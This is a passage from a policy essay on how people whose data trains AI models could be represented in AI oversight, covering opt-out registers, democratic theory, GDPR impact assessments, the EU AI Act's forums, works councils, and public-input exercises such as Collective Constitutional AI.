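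A better technique is private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A developer could use it to learn which e-mail addresses in its corpus belong to people who have opted out, without showing the corpus to the register's operator. The protocol needs more computing than a simple comparison. The operator would also have to limit queries, or a developer could submit every possible phone number as if it came from its corpus.

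The register could also store less about each person. A list of people who don't want AI companies to use their data is not very sensitive, but it becomes sensitive if it connects Ida's name to her username on a health forum. An e-mail address or username can be matched without a name, so she could register each one separately, with nothing to show that they belong to the same person. Only her name and town would have to be stored together.

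## Representing affected people in AI oversight

A register can relay Ida Brandsma's refusal, but it gives her no say in what a developer collects or a government allows. Someone else would have to represent her on those questions, along with millions of other people who may want something different.

### What makes someone a representative

In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four senses of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. A representative may resemble the people she stands for, as a beekeeper on a panel would resemble Ida. She may symbolise them, as a monarch symbolises a country, or act in their interests. The fourth sense, which Pitkin called formalistic, concerns how she got the position and how people can hold her to account.

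The formalistic sense is the most useful for AI oversight, since almost anyone can claim to act in the interests of people who have never heard of them. It also matters what the representative can do. Ida can vote for or against her member of parliament at each election, and can expect whoever holds the seat to have a say in laws that bind developers. noyb can take a developer to court, but Ida did not choose it and cannot dismiss it. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks e-mail addresses helps Ida without any authority from her.

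A representative's lack of authority hardly matters when everyone affected wants the same thing, such as keeping card numbers out of chatbots' answers. It becomes a problem when a patients' association wants developers to train on people's accounts of allergic reactions, so that chatbots give better advice, but Ida wants her account left out.

### A say for everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, compares it with the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to the decision. If the Dutch parliament writes a rule on scraping, the all-subjected principle includes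 people under Dutch law, while the all-affected principle also includes a Kenyan blogger whose posts a Dutch developer collects. Valentini concludes that neither principle suits every case.

The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on the decision. Keeping health forums in a developer's corpus affects Ida, while dropping them affects patients who would have received better advice. Nobody can list the affected people before knowing the options, and choosing the options is itself a decision. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, but that the principle then no longer limits who is included. For a chatbot with users and training data from all over the world, the principle would include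 nearly everybody.

If people's interests are what entitle them to a say, it is also unclear why their votes should count equally. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses several ways to weight votes. One weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her. Another, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions as they like.

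Suppose 200,000 people harmed by a chatbot's answers want it to refuse questions about private individuals, and ten million users do not. The decision matters 20 times as much to each harmed person as to each user. Under the last rule, everyone has 100 points. The harmed people spend all of theirs on this question, and the users spend one each.

| Rule | Votes for refusing | Votes against | Share in favour |
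|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 200,000 | 10 million | 2% |
| Votes in proportion to the stake | 4 million | 10 million | 29% |
| 100 points each to spread over many decisions | 20 million | 10 million | 67% |

Somebody has to choose the rule, and that choice decides the result. Weighting by stake also requires somebody to measure how much a false accusation matters compared with a convenient answer. The points system avoids that measurement, but Ida would have to know the vote was taking place.

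*Proximity Principle Adieu* adds that such principles determine who should vote on a question but not which questions should be put to a vote. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's claim that a chatbot should not call him a murderer does not depend on what most users prefer, whatever weight each vote gets.

In practice, organisers usually choose whom to consult. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes selecting stakeholders by harm, urgency, legitimacy and power. For software that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit crimes, it recommends including civil society groups that can represent them. For an algorithm used in cancer treatment, it would include patients as well as doctors and data scientists. This works when a system affects an identifiable group. A general chatbot affects people who have little in common, and some of them, such as people mentioned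 in old forum posts, have no organisation to represent them.

*The Right to AI* (2025) gives data production as one of four grounds for letting communities take part in AI governance. Ida has a claim on that ground because she wrote her post. But Holmen wrote nothing about a murder, and Ben, whom the police detained over his tattoo in Viljoen's example, gave the company no data. A council only of people who produced training data could exclude both of them.

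### Asking people before the processing starts

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to write a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Training on billions of web pages that include health data would normally qualify. Under Article 35(9), the controller must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. Because the assessment comes before processing, the developer could still leave out Ida's forum.

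Few controllers seem to consult representatives of the people whose data they process. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) covers the EU's own institutions, which follow a parallel rule. Of the 79 impact assessments that the European Data Protection Supervisor analysed, only three documented that the institution had consulted representatives of data subjects. In 37 of the 79, the institution also failed to assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms properly, which a representative might have noticed. The survey covered administrative data and left out police and judicial work, where consultation would probably be harder.

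The only comparable figure for other organisations comes from *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026), a small survey of 29 people who had worked on impact assessments, mostly in commercial or public services. Five of them, about 17%, said that their teams included representatives of the individuals concerned. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through professional networks and social media, and even with a random sample of 29 the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 35%. An organisation can also consult people without putting them on the team, just as an EU institution can consult them without recording it. Neither survey was about AI developers.

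The words "where appropriate" give controllers a lot of discretion. Utrecht University's *Obtaining, Consulting, and Dealing with Data Subjects’ Views of the Processing* advises researchers at the university that seeking data subjects' views is less relevant when the researchers have no link with them or when it would take disproportionate effort. A scraper could give the same reasons for not consulting Ida as it gives for not notifying her.

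But Article 35(9) also mentions representatives, and a developer that can't write to millions of forum members can still easily write to a patients' federation, a consumer organisation and noyb. It is therefore hard to argue that consulting anyone is impossible. SMIT's *Where are the Missing Data Subjects* (2024), a policy brief on smart cities, concludes that controllers need more specific guidance before the provision can have much effect.

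The EDPB has made it slightly harder for controllers to skip consulting affected people. Under its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026), adopted in March for public consultation, controllers have to record the views they received or explain why participation was not appropriate or possible. The possible conclusions of an assessment include abandoning the processing, for instance on the advice of data subjects. A regulator that reads the completed form will see if the section on participation is empty, but the public may not, because the EDPB leaves the controller to explain whether it intends to publish the assessment. The controller also chooses whom to consult and can disregard their views.

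### What the AI Act offers

The AI Act established an Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), an appeal by 35 organisations and researchers, calls it the only formal mechanism for involving civil society in carrying out the Act. The Commission appointed 174 members in June 2026 from more than 700 applicants, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Members serve for two years and elect their co-chairs.

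artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts only 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about 21%. ECNL, a group that promotes civil society rights, has a seat on the forum and an interest in more seats for groups like itself. Still, its figure may overstate the representation of affected people, because trade associations can register as non-profits too.

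The forum also started late. The Commission selected its members nine months after applications closed, so the forum missed the work on the guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems and the negotiations over the AI Act amendments that took effect in July. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but it cannot inspect training data or delay a model. The Commission must consult the forum when asking for technical standards, but otherwise the forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the Board. By contrast, the Act lets the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts, alert the AI Office on its own initiative when a general-purpose model may pose certain serious risks.

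Ida might gain more from the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), public bodies and private providers of public services must assess most kinds of high-risk system before using them. The rule also covers companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so Ida's life insurer would have to describe which groups its software is likely to affect and how it might harm them. This duty, like the others for high-risk systems, will apply from December 2027.

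But the insurer does not have to consult those groups. Deployers "could involve" representatives of people whom a system is likely to affect, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*. Gill-Pedro, a law lecturer at Lund University, notes that the European Parliament added the assessment to the Act, that the member states contested it, and that critics fault the final version for not requiring meaningful engagement. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, told the Commission that such engagement is essential and asked it to consult widely on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in.

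The Act also lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, even if the breach doesn't affect them personally. This helps with the insurer's inference about Ida's allergy, which involves none of her training data. An organisation could complain without having to find a beekeeper. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, whereas under the GDPR people can go to court if a data protection authority fails to deal with theirs. For general-purpose models, the Act gives companies that build on a model a formal right to complain to the AI Office, but it doesn't give that right to people in Ida's position.

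### Works councils

Works councils, which represent employees in several European countries, have more power than any of these. In the Netherlands, a company with at least 50 workers must have one, elected by the staff. The employer needs the council's consent for rules on handling staff data and for systems that can monitor staff. If the council refuses, the employer needs a court's permission instead. If the employer goes ahead without either, the council can have the decision annulled.

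Suppose a bus company in Groningen wants software that scores drivers on their braking. The company's works council can ask what data the software uses, demand that nobody lose a job over a score, and withhold its consent until the company agrees. The drivers know who represents them and can elect somebody else. German works councils have similar rights over monitoring technology, with a conciliation committee to settle disputes. Since 2021 they have also had the right to bring in an expert when they have to assess AI, normally at the employer's expense.

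A works council has power only over what the employer controls. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so the court did not regard the arrangement as monitoring. The Groningen council could keep the braking software out of the company's buses, but it could not stop the software's maker from training on data from drivers elsewhere. It also could not act for Jan de Vries, who has retired and no longer has a vote, even if the company sold his old driving records to the maker.

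The arrangement works because the employer needs something from people it can identify, and they were already a group before the dispute, but neither condition holds for people whose data is collected in a web crawl.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Organisers can also create a group by inviting people to take part. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several early attempts, including OpenAI's grants for "democratic inputs" and the assemblies organised by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. That year, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, tried to train a model on principles chosen by members of the public.

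Anthropic was then using a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Further training makes the better kind of answer more likely. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

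Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The score of a statement s was the product, over the groups g, of the estimated probability that a member would agree with it:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

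The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, a threshold that gave them as many separate ideas (95) as Anthropic's own constitution. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one supported a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, since the larger group had nearly twice as many members. But the statement would score only 0.38 and fail. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass.

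*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because multiplying the two groups' approval rates stops the larger group from outvoting the other. But this protects only the groups that the software finds. If people with severe allergies make up 3% of each group and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.94.

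About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, with everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two models did about equally well on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%). The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

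The public model was an experiment, but it had a small effect on the product. Anthropic said in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respecting disability rights, taken from this research. It has since replaced the list of principles with a much longer document of its own.

Participants had no say over the training data. The researchers discarded proposals that a constitution could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They would presumably also have discarded a demand to keep forum posts out of training. They acknowledge that the people whose data trains language models have no meaningful part in shaping those models.

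### OpenAI's survey and the citizens' panels

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, and each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Model Spec.

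The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposals, adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. It explained that participants had judged single answers and could not weigh wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. It also said it was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules. The researchers did not show participants the final proposals to check that the proposals reflected their views. OpenAI's later statement *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

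Participants in both exercises mostly voted on their own. In citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, people have time to hear experts and talk to each other. In late 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed chatbots in small groups and answered the same questions before and after, so that the organisers could measure how their opinions changed. Meta was free to ignore the results.

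In early 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing AI. The panel gave its recommendations to politicians who were preparing the EU's priorities for the next five years. EU negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not influence it.

### Consultation after the decision

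Critics such as the sociologist Mona Sloane call this "participation-washing", or consulting the public to make an organisation's decisions look legitimate. The charge fits these exercises in one important respect, because participants could influence how a chatbot answers but could not prevent a company from collecting data, training a model or releasing it. Government consultations have a similar problem. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how the United States, Colombia and Australia invited comments on AI, and concluded that policymakers "are not really listening".

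OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns about the exercise, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps. It calls the exercise a first iteration and has published the data. Huang and colleagues also published their data and the code they used to write the constitution, so that others could criticise their choices. They argue that without such exercises a small group of developers would decide alone. They think people may accept principles they disagree with if the process for choosing them was fair. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly describes the aim as legitimacy rather than agreement.

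A fair process requires that participants be able to change the outcome. Participants in OpenAI's exercise changed parts of the result, but the company decided which parts. By contrast, before Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018, parliament promised that the government would respond to every recommendation. The assembly's proposals on abortion led to a referendum in which voters changed the constitution. An AI company could similarly promise, before it knows what participants will recommend, to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

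### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

The latest American plans would give outsiders much better access to AI companies. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

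An auditor could find out things that Ida can't, such as whether a developer really filters out health data, if the standards cover that question. But the developer hires the auditor. A listed company also pays for the audit of its accounts, yet that auditor reports to the shareholders, who can vote on the appointment and read the report. The people whose data trains a model have no comparable rights.

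Members of Congress have proposed putting government staff inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes one such proposal, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators would answer to a regulator in the Commerce Department, and through it to elected politicians, but Ida has no vote in the United States. The plans are also mainly about dangerous capabilities, which a model can have even if every document in its training data was lawful.

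In these plans, as Reuters and Transformer describe them, nobody has the job of representing people whose data trains the models. Congress could change that with a small addition, for example by letting consumer groups, unions and patients' organisations submit questions to the evaluators and read a public version of the answers.

### Four designs compared

The main candidates for representing affected people are an organisation that sues or files complaints, a trustee, a panel chosen by lot and a public regulator. The table describes each under current European law and practice.

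| Design | Mandate | Access to information | Power to stop training | Remedy for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative organisation, such as noyb | Official approval and its own members, who are few | What companies publish, answers to access requests, and evidence a court orders them to produce | It can ask a court for an injunction | An end to the breach, and sometimes compensation |
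| Trustee | People who choose to join | What members know and what developers disclose in negotiations | Only over data that members can withhold | Better terms or payment, and a claim against a disloyal trustee |
| Panel chosen by lot | The organiser's invitation and random selection | What the organiser provides | None, unless a law or the organiser grants it | None |
| Public regulator | A law passed by elected politicians | It can demand documents and inspect data | It can order a ban, which the company can challenge in court | Orders to correct or erase data, while fines go to the state |

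A representative organisation saves Ida from having to notice a breach, understand the law and pay a lawyer. It can also object to a whole dataset without finding her post in it. It does less for her when the harm comes from lawful inferences, because it has to show that somebody broke the law.

A trustee would save her from writing to hundreds of developers and could decide on new requests for her, but only after she has joined and identified her posts.

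A panel chosen by lot can discuss harms that no individual right covers, such as an insurer charging all beekeepers more, and can include people who would never join a trust or answer a consultation. But random selection can miss the people with the most to lose. The EU calls a disease rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. A panel of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including someone with a disease that common, so organisers would have to invite patients separately and explain why they gave them extra seats.

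Only the regulator can look into a closed corpus, check whether a developer has honoured an objection and order it to stop. This solves Ida's main problem when a company tells her it found nothing. But she can't make a regulator act quickly. Holmen's complaint was still pending in November, and the Italian fine against OpenAI failed over a question of competence.

A regulator could borrow from the other designs without waiting for a new law. When it examines a developer's balancing test, it could show the documents in confidence to a panel chosen by lot and to a few organisations that represent patients, workers and consumers. It could ask them what people could reasonably have expected, and publish its reasons if it disagrees with their answers. Ida would still not have chosen anyone on that panel, but she could read what they said and complain to her member of parliament if the regulator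 ignored it.
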